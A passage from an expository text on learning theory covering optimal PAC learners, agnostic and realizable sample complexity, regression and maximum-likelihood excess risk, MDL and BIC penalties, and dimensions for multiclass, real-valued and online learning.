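A low average error does not guarantee a low error with high probability. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier result that some versions of this learner have an error of order d/(δn) with probability δ. Cutting δ to a tenth can then require ten times the data to keep the same error, whereas the lower bound grows only with ln(1/δ).

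The solution was to take a majority vote among classifiers. Hans Simon analysed two classifiers that fit separate blocks of m messages each. If the first has error rate e, it gets about em messages in the second block wrong. The second classifier fits all of these, so the classical bound limits its error rate on such messages to order d ln(em/d)/(em). The probability that both classifiers are wrong on a new message is e times this rate, so it is at most of order d ln(em/d)/m. Since e is at most of order d ln(m/d)/m, the factor ln(m/d) shrinks to about ln ln(m/d). For d = 6 and a million messages, it falls from 12 to 2.5. A vote among three classifiers is wrong only when at least two of them are, so its error rate has a bound of the same order.

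Hanneke removed the remaining factor by letting the training sets overlap. His algorithm sets aside part of the sample and divides the rest into three blocks. It then calls itself three times on the part set aside, and each call adds a different two of the three blocks to its training data. The classifiers from any one call have never seen the block it leaves out, while the classifiers from the other two calls fit that block perfectly. The proof assumes by induction that each call's majority vote already has an error of order d/m. Then em/d is a constant, and so is its logarithm. The result is a sample complexity of order

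(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

Hanneke's algorithm needs about m^0.79 classifiers for m examples, or roughly 1,500 for 10,000 examples. Larsen proved that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 and practitioners already used widely, is also optimal. Bagging draws random samples with replacement from the training data, fits a classifier to each and takes a majority vote. Larsen's theorem requires 18 ln(2m/δ) classifiers, which is 262 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) gives another optimal learner, with explicit bounds on the computation needed for training and prediction.

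Aden-Ali and colleagues needed only three classifiers. They split the sample into three equal blocks, fitted one classifier to each and took the majority vote. They proved that the vote's expected error is optimal and that its high-probability bound is at most a ln ln factor too large. They conjectured that a better proof would remove this factor, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy found one in 2026. The blocks have to be separate to guarantee the optimal rate. Simon's version trained the second classifier on two blocks and the third on all three, and Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that, despite the extra data, it is worse than optimal by the ln ln factor for some classes.

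These theorems are about rates. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound is 10^7, so for the five-word filter with the usual ε and δ, the bound requires about 2 billion messages, while the older bound with the logarithm requires about 3,050.

### Between the realizable and the agnostic case

The agnostic rate is the same whether the best rule in the class errs on 1% of messages or 30%. Since the realizable rate is much better, we would expect the bound to tighten gradually as the best error, τ, approaches zero.

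Empirical risk minimisation is no longer optimal once the bound also depends on τ, the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that over a wide range of τ, any proper learner (one that outputs a hypothesis from the class) can have an excess error of order √(τ d ln(1/τ)/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of samples. The lower bound that applies to all learners, proper or not, lacks the ln(1/τ) factor. At τ = 1% this factor is 4.6, so, up to constants, a proper learner can need 4.6 times as much data to reach the excess error given by that bound.

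The paper's own algorithm looks for two nearly optimal rules that often disagree. Exactly one of them is wrong on each message where they disagree, so these messages account for a good part of both rules' mistakes. On the remaining messages, the best rule therefore has an error below τ. The algorithm repeats this step on the messages where the two rules agree. Finally, it trains one rule for the messages on which some pair disagreed and another for the rest. This removes the ln(1/τ), but it adds a factor of ln⁵(n/d) to a term that matters when τ is very small.

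Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed that factor too. They built on a learner by Philip Long, who had already extended the graph of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth to all conceivable labellings, since in the agnostic case the true labelling may be one that the class cannot produce. The leading term in Long's bound is a multiple of τ greater than one. Mathiasen and colleagues brought it down to τ itself by proving a new limit on the number of connections between labellings. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's error is at most

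τ + C · (√(τ(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n).

This matches the lower bound for every τ, up to the constant C, so the amount of data needed is of order (d + ln(1/δ)) · (τ/ε² + 1/ε). For ε = 0.05, the second factor is 20 when τ is zero, 24 when τ is 1% and 100 when τ is 20%. The dependence on d is the same for every τ. The proven value of C is 7 × 10^8, so this result also establishes the rate without giving usable sample sizes.

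Label noise only partly explains the 1/ε². *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which every input has one correct label, but the rule that assigns the labels lies outside the class. The number of examples needed then depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules differ. If K is infinite, as it is for the five-word filter with unlimited word counts, an earlier result shows that the learner still needs at least order ln(1/δ)/ε² examples. If K is finite, order K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough for a fixed δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. The learner memorises the labels it has seen and combines them with empirical risk minimisation. Two classes with the same VC dimension can therefore need very different amounts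 of data in this setting.

### When the two counts agree

For thresholds, intervals and half-spaces, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. Intervals of a fixed length have only one parameter, the left end, but they shatter two points that lie close together, so their VC dimension is at least 2. Rewriting each weight as u² − v², as Ng did, gives the five-word filter twelve parameters, but its VC dimension remains 6 because the set of rules is the same.

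A general theorem limits how far the dimension can exceed the parameter count p. Suppose that a rule flags the input x when P(θ, x) > 0, where P is a polynomial of degree at most q in the p parameters θ. It may depend on x in any way at all. Fixing n inputs gives n polynomials in θ, and the surfaces on which they equal zero cut the space of parameters into regions. Within a region no polynomial changes sign, so all its parameter settings label the n inputs identically. Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that there are at most (4eqn/p)^p regions when n is at least p. If the class shatters the n inputs, there must be at least 2^n regions. Comparing the two numbers gives

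d ≤ 2p log₂(8eq).

Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum extended this in 1995 to rules that combine s polynomial inequalities, with 8eqs in place of 8eq. The same method gives bounds on the VC dimension of many neural networks.

For the five-word filter, with p = 6 and q = 1, the theorem gives an upper bound of 53 on the VC dimension, almost nine times the true value. But if the degree and the number of inequalities are fixed, the bound is proportional to the number of parameters. Counting parameters then gives a valid upper bound on the order of data needed, however large the parameters or inputs are.

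### One parameter and infinite dimension

The rule that flags x when sin(θx) > 0 has one parameter, θ, but sin(θx) isn't a polynomial in θ, and its sign can change infinitely often as θ grows. Varying θ lets the rule shatter any number of the points 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

To show this, we write θ = 2πt and choose t between 0 and 1 by its binary digits. The i-th digit is 0 if we flag the i-th point and 1 if we don't, and we add a 1 at the end. Multiplying t by 2 moves its digits one place to the left, so at the i-th point, θx is 2π times a number whose fractional part begins with the i-th digit. If that digit is 0, the fractional part lies between 0 and 1/2 and the sine is positive. If it is 1, the fractional part lies between 1/2 and 1 and the sine is negative. For example, to flag 1 and 4 but not 2, we take the digits 0, 1, 0 and a final 1, so t = 5/16. The three sines are then positive,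 negative and positive.

The lower bound implies that no number of examples is enough to learn this class for every distribution. The single parameter can store an unlimited number of labels in its digits, and the rule's outputs on the inputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are those labels in order. Limiting the parameter to b bits makes the VC dimension at most b, because a class of 2^b rules can shatter at most b points.

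Limiting the ranges of θ and the inputs has a similar effect. If θ lies between 0 and Θ and the inputs between 0 and X, each input's label changes at most about ΘX/π times as θ runs through its range. The class then produces on the order of nΘX/π labellings of n points, and it can shatter them only if that number reaches 2^n. With ΘX/π equal to a million, the VC dimension is at most about 25. The VC dimension grows with the logarithm of the range, so even a rapidly oscillating sine rule can be learned from a moderate sample once the ranges are bounded.

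## How does the dimension enter regression, density estimation and data compression?

We derived the bounds so far by counting hypotheses on a list or labellings of a sample and applying the union bound. In linear regression, we can instead calculate the expected error directly, and the dimension d appears as the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries).

Suppose a mail program predicts how many seconds a user will spend reading a message. It describes each message by d numbers, multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds the results. We assume the true reading times follow such a formula plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on n training messages.

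### Least squares with fixed inputs

Let X be the n × d table of message descriptions, β the true coefficients and ε the list of n noise terms, so that the reading times are y = Xβ + ε. The least-squares predictions for the training messages are Py, where

P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

P is a projection matrix that maps y to the nearest list of predictions that some choice of coefficients can produce. Xβ is already such a list, so P leaves it unchanged. The predictions are therefore Xβ + Pε, which differ from the true values Xβ by Pε.

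P is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so the squared length of Pε is εᵀPε. Products of different noise terms average to zero, which leaves σ² times the trace of P. The trace of a product stays the same if we move the first factor to the end, so

tr P = tr((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = tr(d × d identity matrix) = d.

Dividing by n gives an expected excess squared error of σ²d/n on new reading times for messages with the same descriptions as the training messages. Statisticians call this setting fixed design. The noise has variance σ² in each of n directions, but the d coefficients can fit it in only d of them.

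The result is exact and contains no logarithm. It holds for coefficients of any size and does not require Gaussian noise. *Risk bounds in linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2009) gives a version with the rank of X in place of d. For example, if a message's description lists its size in both bytes and kilobytes, the second column adds nothing to the rank or the error.

### New inputs

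Future messages will have new descriptions x, and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over their distribution. The expected excess error on a new message, averaged over the noise, is σ² tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹). If the training messages were perfectly representative, XᵀX would equal nΣ and the error would again be σ²d/n. For new messages from a different source, *Invariant Kernels* (2025) uses the same calculation to get (σ²/n) tr(Σ_S⁻¹Σ_T), where Σ_S describes the training inputs and Σ_T the new ones. This trace need not be d. Doubling every number in the new descriptions would quadruple the excess error.

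For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the expected value of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). Substituting this, as *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) does, gives an expected excess error of

σ²d/(n − d − 1) for n > d + 1.

With d = 10 and n = 100, the excess error is 10σ²/89, or 0.112σ², compared with 0.1σ² for fixed inputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 seconds, σ² is 100, and the expected squared error on a new message is 111.2. By the same formula, reaching an excess error of e takes d(1 + σ²/e) + 1 examples. For e = 0.1σ², that is 111 examples with ten coefficients and 221 with twenty.

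No other distribution of inputs makes the problem much easier. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that if the coefficients can be anything, every learner has a worst-case excess error of at least σ²d/(n − d + 1). The proof uses an example's leverage, which is how much its own prediction changes when its outcome changes by one unit. The leverages of n + 1 examples are the diagonal entries of their projection matrix, so they sum to its trace, d, and average d/(n + 1). Mourtada showed that least squares achieves the smallest worst-case excess error whatever the distribution of inputs, and that this error is σ² times the expected value of h/(1 − h), where h is the leverage of the new example. This function is convex, so its expected value is at least its value at the average leverage, which is d/(n − d + 1).

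The table gives the excess error for d = 10, in units of σ².

| Training examples | Fixed inputs | Gaussian inputs | Lower limit for any random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.83 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |

With 12 examples, there is usually some direction in which the inputs hardly vary, so the data barely determine the coefficients in that direction.

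The worst-case expected error is much larger for word counts than for Gaussian inputs. There is always some chance that a given word appears in none of the training messages. The data then don't constrain its coefficient, so the error can be arbitrarily large when the word appears in a new message. Mourtada's theorem shows that the worst-case expected error for such inputs is infinite at any sample size, so a guarantee on the expected error has to assume a limit on the coefficients.

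The true relation also need not be linear. Mourtada proved that if the inputs rarely fall near any one hyperplane and have few extreme values, the excess error over the best linear rule is still at most about σ²d/n when n is much larger than d. Here σ² must account for the error of the best linear rule as well as the noise.

### Maximum likelihood

In density estimation, the learner predicts a probability distribution. Each member θ of a d-parameter family assigns an observation x the probability (or density) p_θ(x). The log-loss, −ln p_θ(x), is large when x was predicted to be unlikely. The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ has the lowest total log-loss on the sample. If the data come from a member θ* of the family, we want to know how much higher the expected log-loss on a new observation is for θ̂ than for θ*.

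The expected log-loss is lowest at θ*. Its matrix of second derivatives there is the Fisher information, F, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from θ*. Near θ*, the excess loss is therefore about

½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀF(θ̂ − θ*).

The gradient of the average training loss at θ* is zero on average, and its covariance matrix is F/n, because for a correct model F is also the covariance matrix of the gradient for a single observation. At θ̂ the gradient is zero, so θ̂ − θ* is about −F⁻¹ times the gradient at θ*. Its covariance matrix is therefore about F⁻¹(F/n)F⁻¹ = F⁻¹/n, and

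expected excess log-loss ≈ ½ tr(F · F⁻¹/n) = d/(2n).

The Fisher information cancels, which again leaves the trace of the identity matrix. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the Fisher information F is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the variance of the observed frequency of heads is θ(1 − θ)/n. Half their product is 1/(2n), which does not depend on θ.

For Gaussian noise of known variance, the excess log-loss is the excess squared error divided by 2σ², so the regression result σ²d/n also becomes d/(2n). *Finite samples inference and critical dimension for stochastically linear models* (2022) bounds the error of the approximations behind this argument at finite sample sizes.

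According to *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019), as n grows, 2n times the excess loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). With ten parameters and 1,000 observations, the excess averages about 0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. No estimator can improve on this rate in general when the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the covariance of the gradient need not equal the matrix of second derivatives, so the two may not cancel and the excess can be much larger than d/(2n).

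### The cost of coding the parameters

A good code gives short codewords to likely data. Ignoring rounding, the best code for a distribution p uses ln(1/p(x)) nats for x, where one nat is about 1.44 bits, so the code length is the log-loss. Coding n observations without knowing the true parameters takes about (d/2) ln n more nats on average than using the best code for those parameters.

One way to compress n data points is to send a model's parameters first and then the data, encoded using the model. Stating a parameter to within a distance r takes about ln(1/r) nats. Rounding by r lengthens the code for the data by only order nr², because the log-loss is flat at its minimum. With r = 1/√n, this added length is constant and each parameter takes about ½ ln n nats. Stating the parameters more precisely would lengthen their code by more than it shortened the code for the data.

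*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* makes this comparison for Markov chains, which predict each symbol from the ones before it. The number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses has 10,001 possible values, so stating it exactly takes 13.3 bits. Choosing a frequency from a grid of 100 takes 6.6 bits, and the grid's spacing of 0.01 is comparable to the random error in the observed frequency, which has a standard deviation of up to 0.005. The single-list bound for logistic regression contained the term (d/2) ln(72n) because its list also had a spacing of order 1/√n.

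For a text in 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, a Markov chain that predicts each symbol from the previous one has 27 × 26 = 702 parameters. Over 10,000 symbols, the parameters add 351 ln 10,000 nats to the code length, or 0.47 bits per symbol, and this falls to 0.007 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

*Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (Clarke and Barron, 1990) derives the same extra length for a code that does not encode the parameters and instead uses the average of all distributions in the family, weighted by a prior. The expected extra length is (d/2) ln n + c, where c depends on the prior and the Fisher information. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) obtains a comparable result for dependent observations whose distribution changes over time.

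Jorma Rissanen proved that other codes can't do much better. The encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle* describes his 1986 result as a lower bound on the code length for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. The exceptions are necessary because a code designed for a fair coin has no extra length if the coin is fair. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) attributes the (d/2) ln n term to not knowing the parameter.

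The cost also has an interpretation as a count. Define regret here as the extra code length compared with the best-fitting member of the family in hindsight. The smallest regret that a code can guarantee for every data sequence is approximately

(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det F(θ) dθ.

For a finite family and large n, the corresponding quantity is the logarithm of the number of members. In a continuous family, it acts as the logarithm of the number of distributions distinguishable with n observations. For the coin, the integral is π, so this number is √(πn/2), which is about 12.5 for 100 tosses and 125 for 10,000. With d parameters, the number grows like n^(d/2).

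### From single predictions to a whole sequence

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each observation given the earlier ones. The total code length is therefore the sum of the log-losses of a learner that predicts one observation at a time. After i observations, the expected excess loss on the next is about d/(2i), and

d/2 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ (d/2)(ln n + 0.58).

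The formula d/(2i) is inaccurate for small i, but this affects only the constant. Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid independently found in 1984 that predicting this way gives a total excess loss of (d/2) ln n. Conversely, *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) derives an excess loss of order d/(2n) per observation from this total.

After two tails, plain maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of zero, so its log-loss is infinite if heads comes next. Laplace's rule avoids this by predicting heads with probability (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). On any sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails, its total log-loss is 71.40, compared with 69.31 for always predicting heads with probability ½. The extra loss of 2.08 is close to ½ ln 100, which is 2.30. For 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails, the extra loss is 4.38, and ½ ln 10,000 is 4.61. The gap between the extra loss and ½ ln n stays almost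 constant as the number of tosses, n, grows.

### The penalty in Bayesian model selection

To compare models of different sizes, Bayesian statisticians use the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives the data, averaged over the prior on its parameters. This is the same average that Clarke and Barron used for coding. When n is large, the likelihood is close to its maximum only for parameters within about 1/√n of the best ones in each direction. Those parameters have a share of the prior of order n^(−d/2), so

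ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ ln(maximum likelihood) − (d/2) ln n.

*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) derives the penalty from the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The determinant of this matrix grows like n^d. Gideon Schwarz proposed the right-hand side as a score for choosing between models in 1978. It is now called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and many authors multiply it by −2.

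Under BIC, an extra parameter has to raise the maximum log-likelihood by at least ½ ln n, which is 2.3 for 100 observations and 4.6 for 10,000. In regression with Gaussian noise of known variance, a useless extra input raises the maximum log-likelihood by only ½ on average. The chance that the increase is large enough for BIC to include the input is about 3.2% with 100 observations and 0.24% with 10,000. For the text, a chain that predicts each symbol from the previous one has 676 more parameters than one that ignores context. BIC prefers the larger chain only if it saves at least 0.45 bits per symbol over 10,000 symbols, or 0.007 over a million.

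BIC leaves out the terms that do not grow with n, but *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) points out that ln n is often not large enough to justify omitting them. *Theory as Data Compression* (2026) uses Rissanen's fuller formula, which replaces ln n with ln(n/2π) and includes the integral. At 100 observations, this replacement lowers the penalty per parameter from 2.30 to 1.38, before we add the integral.

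### When the formulas fail

The results for maximum likelihood, coding and BIC assume a regular model. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information is always positive definite. Writing a weight as u² − v² violates the first condition because many pairs (u, v) give the same weight. It violates the second because moving between such pairs leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. Statisticians call models that violate these conditions singular. For these models, *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) replaces the coefficient d/2 with one that is at most d/2.

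The best-fitting parameters must also stay away from the edge of their range. If a coin lands heads 100 times in a row, the best-fitting probability of heads is 1, and the log loss of Laplace's rule exceeds that of the best fit by ln 101, or about 4.6, which is about twice the usual ½ ln n.

Finally, d must stay fixed as n grows, or at least remain much smaller than n. A chain that predicts each symbol from the previous two in the 27-symbol text has 18,954 parameters. For 10,000 symbols, the formula gives 12.6 bits per symbol for the parameters, while writing out the text with no model takes only 4.8.

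## Do other learning problems have a dimension of their own?

The VC dimension applies only to yes/no rules. A program that predicts reading times, sorts mail into folders or classifies messages picked by an opponent needs a different measure. According to *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025), a dimension characterises learnability qualitatively if it is finite exactly when the class is learnable, and quantitatively if it also appears in both the upper and lower bounds on the sample complexity. The VC dimension does both. Several other problems have a dimension that characterises learnability at least qualitatively, but for some problems no such dimension exists.

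### Predicting a number

The pseudo-dimension extends shattering to real-valued functions by turning each prediction into a yes/no answer, according to whether it exceeds a fixed level. It is the largest number of inputs for which we can fix levels, one per input, so that functions in the class produce every pattern of "above" and "not above". For linear functions with d coefficients, the pseudo-dimension is d. It can't be larger because the predictions for any d + 1 inputs satisfy a linear relation that is the same for all coefficients, which rules out at least one pattern, as it did for linear filters. If the functions are bounded, order d/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

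A class can be learnable even if its pseudo-dimension is infinite, because the pseudo-dimension counts differences too small to matter. Suppose we predict the probability that a user opens a message, assuming only that this probability never falls as the sender's reputation score rises. If we pair any number of increasing scores with increasing levels, a nondecreasing function can pass just above or just below each level in any pattern, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

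The fat-shattering dimension, which *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (2021) credits to Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire, requires a margin. At scale γ, the function must lie at least γ above or below the level. For the nondecreasing functions with values between 0 and 1, the dimension is 1/(2γ), rounded down, which gives 10 at γ = 0.05 and 50 at γ = 0.01. Such a function can be γ above one level and then γ below the next only if the next level is at least 2γ higher, which limits how many levels fit between 0 and 1. For the 1-Lipschitz functions of k inputs, the bumps from the covering argument show that the dimension is at least (1/(2γ))^k.

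An infinite dimension at scale γ prevents accurate learning in the agnostic case. If a coin toss labels each input in a large shattered set 0 or 1, any prediction between 0 and 1 has an expected absolute error of ½ on an input outside the sample. But some function in the class lies at least γ above the level s wherever the label is 1 and at least γ below it wherever the label is 0. Its average error is at most ½(1 − s − γ) + ½(s − γ) = ½ − γ. Because the dimension is infinite, there are shattered sets of every size, so the sample can miss almost all the inputs and no amount of data guarantees an excess error below γ.

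Noga Alon, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 1997 that a class of bounded functions is agnostically learnable if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. With the scale measured as above, Philip Long showed in 2001 that a finite dimension at scale γ is enough to reach any excess error above γ. The sample size in his result grew as 1/ε³, and *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) reduced it to a nearly optimal order.

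In the realizable case, a class can be learnable even when its fat-shattering dimension is infinite. *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (2023) describes such a class, in which a learner can identify the function from one example. We can build one by giving each finite set of messages its own code number between 0 and 1/8. The function for that set equals the code on messages outside the set and ¾ plus the code on messages inside it. A single exact value reveals the code and therefore the whole function, yet the class shatters any number of messages at scale ¼. Noise in the values would hide the code, and the fat-shattering dimension would again determine learnability. For exact values, a different quantity based on the graph of labellings determines it, as *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) notes.

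### Choosing among many labels

Now suppose a program files each message in one of many folders. A class Natarajan-shatters a set of messages if we can name two different folders for each message so that, whichever of the two we pick for each one, some rule in the class files all the messages that way. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest such set. With only two folders, it equals the VC dimension. If the number of folders is finite, a class is learnable if and only if its Natarajan dimension is finite.

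With unlimited folders, empirical risk minimisation can fail even on an easy class. Suppose each rule files a set of messages in a folder that no other rule uses and leaves the rest in the inbox. One message in such a folder identifies the rule, so a learner that predicts "inbox" until it sees such a message needs only ln(1/δ)/ε examples. But if the correct rule leaves everything in the inbox, a learner that picks an arbitrary rule fitting the sample may choose one that files every unseen message elsewhere.

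The Natarajan dimension can also fail to reflect how hard a class is to learn. Suppose the first of two messages can go to folders 1, 2 or 3 and the second to A, B or C, and the class allows six combinations: 1A, 1B, 2B, 2C, 3C and 3A. Any two folders for the first message share only one possible folder for the second, so the class does not Natarajan-shatter the two messages. Yet if all six combinations are equally likely, a learner given the correct folder for one message still has two equally likely folders for the other.

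In 2014, Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz based a new dimension on this ambiguity. It uses finite sets of labellings in which, for every labelling and every message, another labelling in the set differs only on that message. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues call such a set a pseudo-cube in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022). The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension is the size of the largest set of messages on which the class produces a pseudo-cube. If we draw a labelling from the pseudo-cube uniformly at random, even a learner that knows all the labels but one is wrong about the last at least half the time. The lower bound for the VC dimension therefore also holds for the DS dimension, so any learner needs order DS/ε examples. The set must be finite because we can't draw uniformly from an infinite one. Brukhim and colleagues give an infinite class that is learnable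 even though, for every rule and every input, another rule in the class differs only on that input.

"A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability" (Brukhim et al., 2022) proves that a multiclass hypothesis class is learnable if and only if its DS dimension is finite. The learner first finds a short list of possible labels for each input, then learns to choose from that list. The paper also uses a construction from topology to build an unlearnable class with Natarajan dimension 1, which answered a question open since 1989 by showing that a finite Natarajan dimension does not guarantee learnability.

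Their sample size grew like DS^1.5. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, brought it down to

n ≥ 9.64 · (DS + ln(2/δ)) / ε,

which matches the lower bound up to a constant. For yes/no rules, the DS dimension is the VC dimension, so the bound also covers the five-word filter. With the usual ε and δ, it requires 2,179 messages, fewer than the 3,050 from the ghost-sample bound.

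The proof confirms a conjecture from 2014 about the graph that connects labellings differing on one message. On any n messages, the number of connections per labelling is at most DS, where a group of g labellings that agree on all the other messages counts as g − 1 connections. If the class produces a finite set W of labellings, with the labels written as numbers, the real-valued functions on W form a space of dimension |W|. Earlier algebraic work had shown that products of powers of the labels, each involving at most DS of the n labels, span this space, so |W| of these products form a basis. A product that leaves out the label of message i has the same value on labellings that differ only on that message. The basis therefore contains at most N_i such products, where N_i is the number of groups of labellings that agree on all the other messages. So at least |W| − N_i basis products involve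 label i. Summing |W| − N_i over all messages gives the number of connections. Since no product involves more than DS labels, this sum is at most DS · |W|.

In the agnostic case, the sample size depends on two dimensions. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, proved a bound that, combined with Pabbaraju's, has the order

DS/ε + (Nat + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

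where Nat is the Natarajan dimension. This is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With Nat = 1 and DS = 100, the DS term is larger than Nat/ε² until ε falls below 1%. At ε = 0.1%, the two terms are 100,000 and 1,000,000. An unlearnable class may have a small Natarajan dimension, but once the DS dimension is finite, the Natarajan dimension determines how fast the data requirement grows for small ε.

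The algorithm again starts with a menu, but in the agnostic case Cohen and colleagues require the menu to include almost all the correct predictions of the best rule. A menu that often contains the true label is not enough. Suppose a third of messages go to folder 0 and the rest are spread evenly over a thousand others. A menu of those thousand contains the right folder two thirds of the time, but any choice from it is almost always wrong, while always choosing folder 0 is right a third of the time.

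### Predicting against an adversary

So far the messages have come independently from one distribution. Now an adversary chooses them one at a time and reveals each correct label after the learner has predicted it. The adversary may use everything that has already happened, but some rule in the class must fit all the labels.

Nick Littlestone's dimension for this problem uses mistake trees. Each node of the tree is a message, with one branch for "spam" and one for "legitimate", and all paths from top to bottom have the same length. A class shatters the tree if, for every path, some rule labels every message on the path according to the branch taken. The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters. Littlestone proved in 1988 that L is exactly the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case.

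No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than L mistakes. The adversary starts at the top of the deepest tree, presents the message there and declares the learner's prediction wrong. It then follows the branch for the correct label and does the same with the next message. It reaches the bottom after L mistakes, and some rule fits all the labels it gave.

A learner can also guarantee no more than L mistakes. It keeps the set V of rules that have fitted every label so far. For each new message, it splits V by the label each rule predicts and chooses the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension, or either label if the dimensions are equal. Suppose V has dimension k. The two parts can't both have dimension k, because joining their trees under the new message would give V a tree of depth k + 1. So the part the learner didn't choose has dimension at most k − 1, and this is the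 part that remains if the prediction is wrong. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, so the learner makes at most L mistakes.

A tree of depth L has 2^L paths, each of which needs its own rule, so L is at most log₂|H|. For a million filters, L is therefore at most 19, the same bound as for the majority vote. L can be even smaller for an infinite class. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives an example with L = 1, in which each rule flags a single point on the real line. A learner that predicts "legitimate" until its first mistake knows the rule from then on.

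The threshold filter has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the threshold lies between 0 and 1. The adversary presents a message with score ½ and declares the learner's prediction wrong. Whichever label is correct, half the interval remains possible, and the adversary next presents a message at the midpoint of that half. After t rounds, the learner has made t mistakes, and an interval of length 2^(−t) still fits all the labels. A learner that guesses at random is still wrong half the time on average if the adversary draws the labels by coin toss. With independent messages, 106 examples were enough for this class because few new messages fall in the small gap where the threshold is still uncertain, whereas the adversary puts every message in that gap.

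If the threshold is stored in b bits, the learner can limit its mistakes to b. It can also make far fewer mistakes if it knows all n messages in advance, but not their labels. The thresholds then produce only n + 1 labellings, so a majority vote makes at most log₂(n + 1) mistakes, or 19 for a million messages. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) cites a general result for this setting. The optimal number of mistakes grows like n if the VC dimension is infinite, like ln n if only the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and stays bounded if both are finite. The paper itself gives exact Littlestone dimensions for intervals and unions of intervals on a finite set of points.

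If no rule fits all the labels, we can measure regret against the best rule in hindsight. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) shows that if this rule makes k mistakes, the best randomised learner has a worst-case expected regret of order √(kL) + L. L therefore plays the role in online learning that the VC dimension plays for independent data, but it can be infinite even for a class with a single real parameter.

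### Learnability that the axioms do not settle

Finding a dimension can be impossible, as Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) showed in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*. ZFC is the standard list of axioms for mathematics. The version published in 2019, *Learnability can be undecidable*, introduces the problem with the example of picking the advertisement whose target group visits a website most often. The learner sees a sample of visitors and must choose one group from a given collection.

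In the critical case, visitors are points between 0 and 1, the groups are all finite sets of points, and the distribution is concentrated on countably many points. Some finite set always has probability close to 1, so the learner must find a finite set that contains a new visitor with probability at least 1 − ε. Returning the sample is not enough, because the distribution may be spread over far more points than the sample contains.

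Whether a learner can succeed depends on whether Alice and Bob can always win a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob at most d of them, and Bob must name a finite set that includes all of Alice's points. If they have a strategy that works for every finite set, the learner can apply Bob's method to every group of at most d points in its sample of m and return everything he names. Suppose Alice receives the sample plus the new visitor, m + 1 points in all. If she doesn't send Bob the new visitor, the points she sends all come from the sample, so the learner's set includes Bob's answer, which contains the new visitor. By symmetry, she sends the new visitor with probability at most d/(m + 1), so the learner's set misses it with at most that probability.

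For whole numbers, Alice can send her largest number, and Bob names all numbers up to it. For real numbers, the answer depends on how many there are. The continuum hypothesis states that the set of real numbers has the smallest uncountable size. If so, we can put them in an order in which each has only countably many predecessors, which we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alice sends the last of her points in this order, along with whichever of her other points has the highest number in the last point's numbering. Bob names the last point and all its predecessors up to that number. Two points are enough, so 39 visitors bring the expected error down to 5%.

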